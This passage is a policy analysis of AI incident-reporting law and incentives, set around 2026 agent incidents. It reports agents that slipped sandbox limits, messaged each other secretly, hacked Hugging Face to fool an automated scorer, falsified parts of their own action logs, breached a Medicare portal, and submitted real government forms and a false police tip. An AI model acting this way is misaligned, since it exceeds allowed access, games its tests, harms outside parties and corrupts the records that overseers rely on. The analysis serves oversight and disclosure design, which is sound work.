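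Carnegie's study of SB 53, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), treats the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. The study concludes that California must still ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It adds that an early choice about how officials triage that information could shape the state's approach for years. The contributors know the subject well, but several have since taken jobs with interested parties. One now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and another works at Anthropic.

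Triage would be easier if officials could check a report against the underlying records. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) notes that state laws require reports but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. SB 53 requires companies to keep the unredacted versions of certain published documents for five years, but this doesn't cover incident logs. A company could file its report on time and then delete the records needed to check it. The October guidance includes a practice on collecting and retaining evidence, but that is voluntary too.

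California may soon expand its rules. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations, which he released on 18 November. They call for more incident reporting, independent testing, and state authority to shut down dangerous models in an emergency, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January.

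Even so, a new duty could be slow to take effect. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California bills ordinarily take effect the following January, unless they pass as urgent bills, which need a two-thirds vote. A bill passed in 2027 could therefore leave the present definition in place until 2028. Moses also expects resistance from the federal Justice Department, which has a task force that targets state AI laws, including California's.

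## What did the AI agent incidents of 2026 show about reporting in practice?

AI agents from several developers sent false information to other organisations or got into their systems. Four of the best-documented cases began between May and July 2026. California's law doesn't seem to have required a report on any of them, and the EU's law may have required one report, so the companies mostly decided for themselves whom to tell and when.

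### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, mainly a research model it never intended to release. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and offline. They found ways to exchange messages and get online, then broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's technical report dates the break-in to 11–13 July.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, and on 16 July it announced that autonomous AI agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether the attack had also affected OpenAI, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which summarises a talk OpenAI gave in August. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July. The next day its staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed login details, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that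 their own agents were the attackers. OpenAI disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent get online without permission and use an improvised message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a hacking test, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop. Another alert followed on 5 July, after agents had knocked out an internal service. The company took the service offline, made fixes and resumed testing on 7 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July alert didn't know about the message board or understand the agents' messages.

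OpenAI was quick to tell the maker of the affected software about a flaw the agents had found. The technical report dates this to 6 July, though the company's shorter account lists it under 8 July. Security teams are used to reporting software flaws to the vendor, but they had no similar routine for agents that cooperate without permission, and news of that cooperation didn't even reach the right people inside OpenAI.

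### An OpenAI agent and Australia's Medicare portal

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Fischer and Presta put the delay at one month, counting from when OpenAI discovered the breach, which was therefore probably in August. OpenAI sent its warning to a general public inbox.

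Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before it finished investigating. It had done so for Hugging Face in July, perhaps because Hugging Face had already announced the attack, whereas the Australian government apparently hadn't noticed anything.

### Gemini and three companies

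In May, Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a hacking exercise run by Irregular, an outside testing firm. The target was supposed to be fictional, but Irregular had accidentally given it the name of a real organisation, and the model had internet access that it shouldn't have had. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* learned of them.

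According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google reported that Gemini stopped once it determined that the companies were real, that it did no damage, and that the incident wasn't a case of misalignment. Although three real companies were hacked, the last claim is plausible, because Google's model had orders to attack a target and attacked the wrong one.

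Irregular told Axios that it had notified all the relevant developers in late July. Google said in its statement that the three companies were informed, but gave no date, and press accounts don't mention anyone notifying a government. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that similar incidents in Irregular's tests involved models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. An unnamed source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. If so, each side could easily have assumed that the other was monitoring the tests.

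### Anthropic's visa forms and police tip

Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports one visa application in May and 19 more in August. The department hadn't processed any of them. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

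The false murder tip to the Philadelphia police came from a different test, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up tasks and carried them out on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't forbidden it to send forms. The police date the tip to 18 July. *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), from the AI incident tracking site Bot Mutiny, reports that the tip went to spam and never reached investigators.

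Anthropic detected the tip in late September, told the police in early October and published an account of both episodes on 9 October. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour.

### How long the reports took

| Case | Event | Who noticed first | Developer knew | Affected party told | Government told | Public told |
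|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 19–20 July | 20 July | EU: reportedly before 21 July | 21 July |
| Medicare portal | June | OpenAI | About August | September | September | By 23 September |
| Gemini | May | Apparently Irregular | Late July or earlier | No date given | No notice reported | 18 September |
| Visa forms | May and August | Anthropic | By early October | By 9 October | By 9 October | 9 October |
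| Police tip | 18 July | Anthropic | Late September | Early October | Early October | 9 October |

Several of these dates are approximate, and so are the delays below. The State Department, the Philadelphia police and the Australian government were each both the affected party and a public authority.

| Case | Event to developer's knowledge | Knowledge to affected party | Knowledge to government | Knowledge to public | Event to public |
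|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 days | 1 day | 2 days at most | 2 days | 10 days |
| Medicare portal | About 2 months | About 1 month | About 1 month | A month or more | About 3 months |
| Gemini | Up to 3 months | Unknown | No notice reported | At least 7 weeks | About 4 months |
| First visa form | Up to 5 months | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | About 5 months |
| Police tip | About 10 weeks | 1 to 2 weeks | 1 to 2 weeks | About 2 weeks | 12 weeks |

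The delay over the police tip seems to have been longer than the two months that the Philadelphia police criticised. Anthropic was unaware for most of that time that anything had happened, so a legal deadline that starts at discovery would have made little difference.

A reporting deadline would have mattered more for the Medicare and Gemini incidents, because OpenAI and Google each knew about theirs for weeks before it became public. If California's 15-day limit had applied to the Gemini incident, Google would have had to tell the state by about mid-August.

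The Hugging Face delay looks short partly because the table measures it from the break-in. An OpenAI team had seen agents getting online about eight weeks before the public announcement.

Other developers learned about the Hugging Face case from OpenAI's announcement. In the Gemini case, the warning came from Irregular, a contractor the developers shared. These developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but the Forum isn't credited in any of the accounts with passing on a warning.

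No regulator was the first to find any of the four incidents. The sample leaves out incidents that nobody has noticed or disclosed, so typical delays could be longer than these.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face case

OpenAI let three outsiders examine what its agents had done. Two came from the evaluator METR and the third from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. They worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and took no payment. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day OpenAI released its technical report.

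Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some agents risked failing their own task to get information for the others. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as out of bounds.

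Agents had falsified part of the record of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators checked. All the falsification they saw was small in scale, but it still matters for incident reporting because transcripts are some of the best evidence of what an agent did.

OpenAI limited what Wijk and colleagues could cover. They concentrated on 7–13 July, although their title page gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. They didn't examine the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, or how OpenAI investigated and planned to fix the problem. They also didn't see OpenAI's technical report before it came out, so they couldn't vouch for it. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise.

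Within those limits, the investigation is strong evidence of how the agents behaved during one week. A regulator can learn very little from it about why OpenAI kept the test running after the alert on 27 June, or why the team that noticed the message board in May didn't get senior staff's attention. Answers to those questions would be more useful to anyone designing a reporting system.

### Did any law require a report?

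California officials found that the Hugging Face case didn't meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The paper doesn't give their reasons, but the most likely one is that the harm was too small. Nobody was hurt, and there is no sign that the damage came close to $1 billion.

It is less clear whether the agents' behavior fell under the state's one category that requires no harm, a model deceiving its developer. Some agents falsified records that a developer would use for monitoring, and the exception for tests designed to provoke deception might not apply, since this test was designed to measure hacking. But the agents reasoned about fooling an automated scorer, not people, and the state would also have needed to find that the deception "materially" increased catastrophic risk.

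| Case | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Below the threshold, according to state officials | Disputed, but OpenAI reported it |
| Medicare portal | No, without injuries or enormous damage | Probably not, if the effects were minor |
| Gemini | No, for the same reason | Probably not, if there was no damage |
| Visa forms and police tip | No, because the models misled officials and not their developer | Probably not, since neither caused a listed harm |

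Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's law covered the Hugging Face case. Fischer and Presta doubt it, but *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that OpenAI did have to report the attack and that future incidents may not be covered. The Act leaves room for dispute because, as DLA Piper (2025) points out, many terms in its definition of a reportable incident are vague or undefined, so it's hard to say whether stolen login details and private code amount to "serious harm to property".

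A Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their incidents before these became public, according to an unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. If that's right, OpenAI reported within two days of its own alert. The EU's code of practice allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

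### Why the EU kept asking questions

The notices came before the AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August. The Office later judged the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, who is responsible for technology policy at the Commission, disclosed this in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes her as saying that the requests covered subjects including security, external evaluation and monitoring. The Anthropic incident in question is the one in which its models compromised three organisations, not the ones involving the visa forms or the police tip.

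The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. It already had reason to ask, because in September it was looking into a separate incident from May, in which thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly took control of a German website. According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), OpenAI had sent the Commission a report on that incident as well.

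The AI Office had not opened a formal investigation by 6 December, although some press accounts describe its October requests as one. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), formal proceedings could start in December or January and could end in fines.

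The case would probably depend on whether the companies had assessed and reduced the risks of their internal research, not on whether they reported late. Legal experts doubt that the Act covers those risks, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. The Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But a company that reports an incident can still be fined for what caused it, and other developers will surely notice if that happens here.

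### Would GovAI's recommendations have helped?

GovAI, a think tank that studies AI governance, published seven recommendations for incident reporting on 18 September, the day Google confirmed the Gemini incidents.

The first is to make developers report near-misses, which might have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI staff saw agents getting online more than six weeks beforehand, so with a 15-day deadline a regulator could have known by mid-June. Reporting the 5 July alert would have been less useful, because even a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 8 July, when the agents were already back online. Either way, somebody at OpenAI would have had to recognise a near-miss, and the people who saw the warning signs didn't treat them as urgent.

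GovAI also wants the rules to cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. At least three of the four cases happened in tests. The change would make more difference in the EU, where it could settle the argument about research, than in California. California's law already covers internal use, and the Hugging Face case still fell below the law's threshold.

Independent investigations of serious incidents and near-misses could have answered questions that remain open, such as why OpenAI let its test continue in June and who was responsible for watching Irregular's exercises, though they wouldn't have sped up any of these reports. According to The Decoder, METR made a similar proposal in the summer that companies log all such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth. An incident as minor as the twenty visa forms that nobody processed probably wouldn't be serious enough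 for an in-depth investigation.

More reliable attribution, meaning ways to trace an agent's actions to the company running it, could have helped in more of these cases than any other measure on the list. Hugging Face might have been able to call OpenAI by 16 July, and the three companies whose systems Gemini got into might have contacted Google in May. The State Department could have asked Anthropic about the first visa form before the other 19 arrived. But an agent using somebody else's login may be hard to trace, and attribution only helps if the recipient checks where a message came from. The Philadelphia police might not have done so for a message in their spam folder.

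A rule requiring developers to preserve certain data would have changed little here, because OpenAI and Anthropic had kept enough records to reconstruct events weeks or months later. It would matter much more for a company that deleted its logs.

GovAI has proposed a trial of safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. The proposal is aimed at cases where a company knows about an incident but hesitates to report it, as in the Medicare and Gemini incidents. Protection for incomplete reports might have persuaded OpenAI to warn Australia before finishing its investigation, if legal worries contributed to the delay. It would not have helped with the police tip during the ten weeks when Anthropic didn't know about it.

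The last recommendation is that developers plan how to fix failures, that someone check whether they do, and that the lessons reach the whole industry. OpenAI resumed its tests two days after the 5 July alert, and agents were online again a day later. An outside check could have prevented this only if OpenAI had kept the tests paused until the check was finished.

The evidence for sharing lessons is better, since Anthropic found its three break-ins because OpenAI had disclosed one. But Anthropic's search covered cybersecurity tests, and the test with the visa forms seems to have fallen outside it. One form had already gone to the State Department by the time of the search, and the other 19 followed in August. A search of every test with live internet access might have stopped those 19.

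## Why do companies hold back, and what would make them report candidly?

Companies have several reasons to wait before reporting an incident, as OpenAI and Google did for weeks after learning of the Medicare and Gemini break-ins.

### Reasons for silence

The most obvious reason companies hold back is liability. A good incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer points out that those details could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

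Company lawyers also can't easily estimate the legal risk. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules to keep AI safe, but that experts doubt US law covers rogue agents. The law might also become stricter. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. If it passed, a developer that candidly reported a hack by its agent might be giving prosecutors evidence against itself.

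Companies also worry about their reputations. *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that listed companies disclosed with attacks that they hid and outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7% after a disclosure and by about 3.6% in the month when outsiders exposed a hidden attack. Some of this difference probably arises because companies hide their worst attacks, so disclosing those attacks would not necessarily have reduced the fall by the full 2.9 percentage points.

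A company that is about to sell shares has an extra reason to be open, because investors can sue if it hides something important. Anthropic disclosed its visa forms and false police tip on 9 October 2026, less than three weeks before it filed for its stock market listing. It is not known whether the listing influenced the disclosure.

Commercial secrets matter most when an incident happens in research. OpenAI's report on Hugging Face, for instance, revealed a model that the company never meant to release. An incident report can also be an information hazard if it explains how an agent got past a safeguard that other companies still use. But both are better reasons to choose the recipients carefully than to tell nobody. A government can keep a secret from rivals and hackers, and the owner of a hacked computer needs the details anyway.

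The last reason companies hold back is that disclosure mostly benefits others. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack helped Anthropic and the three organisations that Anthropic's models had broken into. OpenAI itself got bad press and, later, a formal request for information from the EU.

### A simple model

These reasons fit into a short formula. A company that cares only about its own interests will report an incident if

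b − c + pF > 0

Here b is the company's own benefit from reporting, such as help with fixing the problem, and c is the harm it expects from reporting, including lawsuits and bad publicity. The chance that somebody finds out if the company stays silent is p, and F is the extra penalty it would then face for its silence. All the figures below are invented.

| Situation | b | c | p | F | Result | Does the company report? |
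|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 6 | 0.3 | 10 | −2 | No |
| A safe harbour halves the cost of reporting | 1 | 3 | 0.3 | 10 | +1 | Yes |
| Discovery becomes twice as likely | 1 | 6 | 0.6 | 10 | +1 | Yes |
| A careless safe harbour also halves the penalty for silence | 1 | 3 | 0.3 | 5 | −0.5 | No |

The safe harbour in the last row also protects companies that kept quiet until somebody caught them, so it removes much of the reason to come forward.

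The company's payoff doesn't include the benefit to society. Even if the report were worth 100 to other developers and possible victims, the company at the starting point would still get −2 from reporting and stay silent.

A safe harbour and better detection also work well together. At the starting point, the company reports only if the chance of discovery is above 50%, and the safe harbour lowers that threshold to 20%. But if the chance of discovery were only 5%, the company's net gain from reporting would be −1.5 even with the safe harbour, so making reporting less damaging to the company may achieve little for incidents that nobody outside it could notice.

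### What economists found about sharing security information

Economists have studied similar choices in cybersecurity for more than twenty years. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing information on computer systems security*, assume that each firm sets its security spending to maximise its own profit and can learn from what another firm has spent. Sharing lets a firm reach the same level of security for less money, so each firm spends less. Overall security can rise or fall, depending on whether the shared knowledge makes up for the lower spending. All the firms would gain if everyone shared, but each would gain more by taking the others' information and withholding its own. Sharing therefore tends to break down without some reward or penalty.

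Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) are more optimistic in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*. They assume two firms sell competing products and customers prefer the more secure one. The firms choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then set their prices. In this model, sharing and investment reinforce each other. Sharing is also more valuable when the two products are close substitutes, and large firms gain more from it.

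For control incidents, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn's free-riding problem seems more likely than the gains in Gal-Or and Ghose's optimistic model. That model might suggest that leading AI developers have plenty to gain, because they are large and sell similar products, but its assumption about customers fits AI agents badly. The victims in 2026 included Hugging Face, a government health portal and a police department, and someone choosing a chatbot may not care much about any of them. Gal-Or and Ghose's model is more plausible for jailbreaks, which directly affect a developer's own product.

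Neither of these models has a regulator that punishes firms for not reporting. Laube and Böhme (2016) add one in *The economics of mandatory security breach reporting to authorities*. They assume that firms gain little from reporting, so the regulator audits them and fines those with unreported breaches. But an auditor can't tell whether a firm hid a breach or never noticed it. Even when Laube and Böhme assume that reports are very useful to other firms, they find it hard to set a fine that makes the law do more good than harm.

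An auditor who visited Anthropic in August could have found that the false police tip had gone unreported, but Anthropic didn't know about the incident until late September. A fine would have punished the company for failing to report something it didn't know about. But if companies are always excused for what they don't know, they have a reason not to look for incidents. One solution is to require companies to monitor their agents and keep records, and to penalise those that don't. The voluntary October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA recommends tamper-resistant logs, which would help an auditor establish what a company knew.

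### How aviation got pilots to report

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

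The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded in 1975 by inviting pilots to report their mistakes. Many didn't trust it, because the FAA could also take away their licences. In 1976 it therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports instead. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System still works in much the same way:

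1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or member of the cabin crew sends NASA a report. The person's name and contact details are on a separate strip.
2. NASA's analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read the report. They can phone the person if something is unclear.
3. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it without keeping a copy. It also removes details from the report that could identify anybody.
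4. If there is an urgent danger, NASA alerts the FAA and others who can fix it. The anonymous reports go into a public database.

The returned strip can protect the pilot from penalties. If the FAA later learns of the mistake from another source, it can still record a violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence. To qualify, the pilot must have sent the report within 10 days of the violation or of becoming aware of it. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or cases where the pilot was unqualified or incompetent. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached.

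In the model, confidentiality keeps c low. The chance of discovery is often high, because a controller may well have seen the plane at the wrong altitude. A pilot who doesn't report also loses the protection. Pilots have an unusually large b, because they could die in the next accident.

NASA has received more than two million reports and now gets roughly 100,000 a year. This is good evidence that people will report when they trust the recipient. It is weaker evidence of how much the reports improved safety, because aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over the same decades. The reports also can't show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people saw it and didn't report it.

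An AI version would face difficulties that NASA's doesn't. There are hundreds of thousands of American pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so removing a company's name may not conceal its identity. Anyone who follows the industry would recognise a report about 1,200 agents attacking a company that hosts AI models. The government's new channel also lacks NASA's neutrality. The Super Intelligence Force, which is designing it, has one subcommittee for incident reporting and another for law enforcement, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026). A developer could reasonably wonder how much information the two subcommittees will share with each other.

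The aviation system also protects individuals, whereas the AI laws put the duty to report on companies. The FAA's separate programme for airlines is a closer precedent. Under it, the FAA does not fine an airline that reports an inadvertent violation before the agency hears of it, stops the violation immediately, and carries out a lasting fix that the agency accepts. But a system for individuals might have been useful to the OpenAI team that saw an agent get online in May 2026, because a team member could have sent a short report to a neutral body without waiting for the company's lawyers.

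### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The other precedent protects companies. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act lets them exchange "cyber threat indicators", meaning technical information about things like an attacker's methods or a software flaw, with each other and with the government. If they follow its rules, it provides several protections:

- Nobody can sue them for sharing the information.
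- Competitors can exchange it without breaking antitrust law.
- Members of the public can't get it through freedom of information requests.
- Regulators can't use it to take enforcement action against the company's lawful activities.
- The company keeps its trade secrets and legal privilege.

In return, companies must remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat. To be protected when they share with the government, they generally must use a channel run by the Department of Homeland Security.

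Few companies used that channel to contribute information. In June 2018, two and a half years after the Act passed, Nextgov reported that only six organisations outside the federal government were sending indicators through the automated system, while about 190 had signed up to receive them. In 2024 the department's inspector general found that the number of indicators shared through the system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. Much of that drop came from one federal agency's withdrawal, so it doesn't show that companies lost interest.

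The early figures are what the model would predict. The Act cut the cost of sharing, but sharing was voluntary, and companies could receive everyone else's indicators without contributing, as in Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn's account. But companies also exchange warnings outside the automated system, both directly and through industry groups, and the Act protects those exchanges too. Banks and utilities evidently value these protections, because they were among the industries that asked Congress to extend them through 2035, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups want cyber threat-sharing law renewed through defense authorization bill*.

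Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*, writes that Congress let the Act's protections lapse in January. But according to EconoTimes, a law approved on 2 September set a new expiry date of 11 December. As of 8 December 2026, Congress had not yet renewed the Act beyond that date.

Even a permanent renewal would only partly help AI developers. If an agent found a flaw in another company's software, the developer could probably share the technical details under the Act. A model that deceives its testers or sends the police a false tip isn't obviously a cyber threat, so the Act might not cover a report about it. The Act also protects companies only from lawsuits over sharing information. OpenAI could have told Hugging Face about the attack without being sued for the disclosure, but Hugging Face could still have sued OpenAI over the attack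 itself.

### The liability advice of November 2026

The Super Intelligence Force discussed broader protection on 12 November. Its members considered how banks, energy companies and other operators of critical infrastructure could report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026).

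Later that month the task force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The task force said agencies should offer at least 12 months of flexibility to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. It argued that existing security standards may be out of date now that AI makes attacks more dangerous. It also wanted agencies to simplify overlapping reporting rules and protect infrastructure operators from punitive action.

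The White House turned this into a memo on 7 December. According to Geller's *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (2026), agencies should immediately review their policies and find lawful ways to "encourage voluntary and proactive information sharing". Stan adds that the memo applies to incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose, and that companies must still fix the vulnerabilities they report. The News International's *White House sends urgent message to private sector over cyber threat information* (2026) describes the memo as a temporary fix in case Congress doesn't renew the 2015 Act.

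A memo is a poor substitute for the Act, however, because it can tell federal agencies to be lenient with a company but can't stop a customer from suing or give rivals an antitrust exemption. Agencies also have yet to propose the protections, so a company that reports an incident before they do can't know what it will get in return.

The advice is also mainly for victims of attacks. It would help a power company hacked by an AI agent, and perhaps a developer whose own systems were the target, but it doesn't clearly help a developer whose agent did the hacking. At the November meeting, the task force treated standards for developers' incident reports as a separate matter, and the accounts of that work contain no mention of legal protection.

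Developers have mostly heard threats instead. In October the task force told them that it wouldn't tolerate delayed notification, and *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) describes the administration as embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety. In the model, the government is lowering c for victims and raising F for developers. Raising F can work, but only if a developer's silence is likely to be discovered.

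### Whistleblowers

Employees can make discovery more likely. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees exposed about 17% of the cases that outsiders or staff brought to light. In healthcare, where whistleblowers can often collect a share of the money the government recovers, the figure was 41%, compared with 14% in other industries. Rewards may explain much of the gap, though healthcare could differ in other ways.

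AI developers have sometimes made it harder for staff to speak out. In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws weren't enough, because those laws focus on illegal conduct and many AI risks aren't yet regulated.

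California's SB 53 partly addresses this. A developer may not punish a protected employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously inside the company, and must update them every month on the company's response. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who found the agents' message board while fixing a server might not qualify. The danger must also be very large, so an employee who reported something like the Medicare breach could struggle to show that the law applied.

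The EU protects more people, but for a different kind of report. Since August 2026, its whistleblower directive has protected employees, contractors and former staff who report breaches of the AI Act. The EU AI Office also runs a channel that accepts anonymous reports. If the Act doesn't apply to internal research, though, someone who reports an accident in a test may be protected only if they reasonably believed the Act applied.

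Whistleblowers can't report what nobody at the company has noticed, and managers who fear leaks could share bad news with fewer colleagues. Whistleblowers would still be useful in cases like the Hugging Face attack, where staff had seen warning signs. Independent researchers also make it more likely that incidents are discovered. According to the Reuters story, they found some of the 2026 incidents before the developers disclosed them. These researchers need their own legal protection.

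### Do safe harbours let companies off too easily?

The main objection to a safe harbour is that liability is supposed to make companies careful. If a developer can avoid the consequences of a break-in by reporting it, it has less reason to prevent the next one, and the victims may be left to pay for the damage. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, instead wants the law to make AI companies liable for their systems' conduct.

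In an earlier paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposed punitive damages for companies whose AI causes modest harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe. No company could pay for the catastrophe itself, so courts would have to charge for the risk beforehand. This would give developers a strong reason to be careful. But other developers most need to learn from incidents that narrowly avoid a catastrophe, and his proposal would make candid reports of those incidents very expensive.

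Kaplow and Shavell (1994) partly answer this in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, which shows that a government can reward reporting without giving up much deterrence, so long as those who report still pay roughly what they would have expected to pay by staying silent. In the model's invented figures, a silent company has a 30% chance of losing 10, so an incident costs it 3 on average. Suppose a safe harbour cuts the cost of reporting from 6 to 3.9. Reporting also brings a benefit of 1, so a company that reports loses 2.9, slightly less than if it stayed silent. It therefore reports, and still has almost as much reason to avoid the incident. A safe harbour that cut the cost to zero would also get the report, but would leave the company with nothing to lose from an incident.

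Real governments don't know these numbers, so they can't set the discount so precisely. They can, however, attach conditions, and existing American programmes already contain most of the useful ones:

| Worry | Condition that answers it | Where it already exists |
|---|---|---|
| A company confesses only when someone is about to catch it | It must report before the authority finds out | The FAA's programme for airlines |
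| A company reports the same problem repeatedly and never fixes it | It must carry out a lasting fix | The FAA's programme for airlines |
| A company protects itself after deliberate wrongdoing | The protection excludes crimes and deliberate violations | The aviation reporting system |
| Victims lose their compensation | The company avoids punishment but still pays for the harm | Antitrust leniency |
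| A company hides evidence by putting it in a report | Courts can't use the report but can use the underlying records | CIRCIA, the 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents |

Antitrust leniency is especially relevant to victims. The first member of a cartel to confess to the US Justice Department can escape prosecution. It must try to compensate the victims, and if it also helps them with their lawsuits, it pays for the harm it caused instead of three times that amount. Victims may do better with leniency, because without a confession they might never learn that the cartel existed. Leniency could likewise help the three companies that Gemini broke into, if they hadn't noticed the intrusion themselves.

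A reasonable safe harbour for AI developers would waive fines when a developer makes a prompt and honest first report, even an incomplete one, but still let victims claim their actual losses. It would have helped OpenAI more in the Medicare case than in the Hugging Face case, which the victim had already made public. But an American safe harbour couldn't have protected OpenAI from Australian law, and a developer whose agents can reach computers in any country will have to consider the strictest government that might learn of the report.

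## How do outside researchers report dangers they find?

Outside researchers often find flaws by breaking the developer's terms of service, and a safe harbour for developers would not protect these researchers. They also have to work out whom to tell and when they can safely publish.

### How it works for software

For ordinary software, security researchers mostly follow a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company that makes the software, then keeps the details secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days, while the company confirms the flaw and writes a patch. The researcher then publishes the details so that users know why they should install the patch. The deadline also makes the report harder for the company to ignore, because the flaw may become public even without a patch.

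If a flaw affects several companies, the researcher can report it to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC contacts the companies, gives them a shared platform called VINCE, and helps them agree on when to publish.

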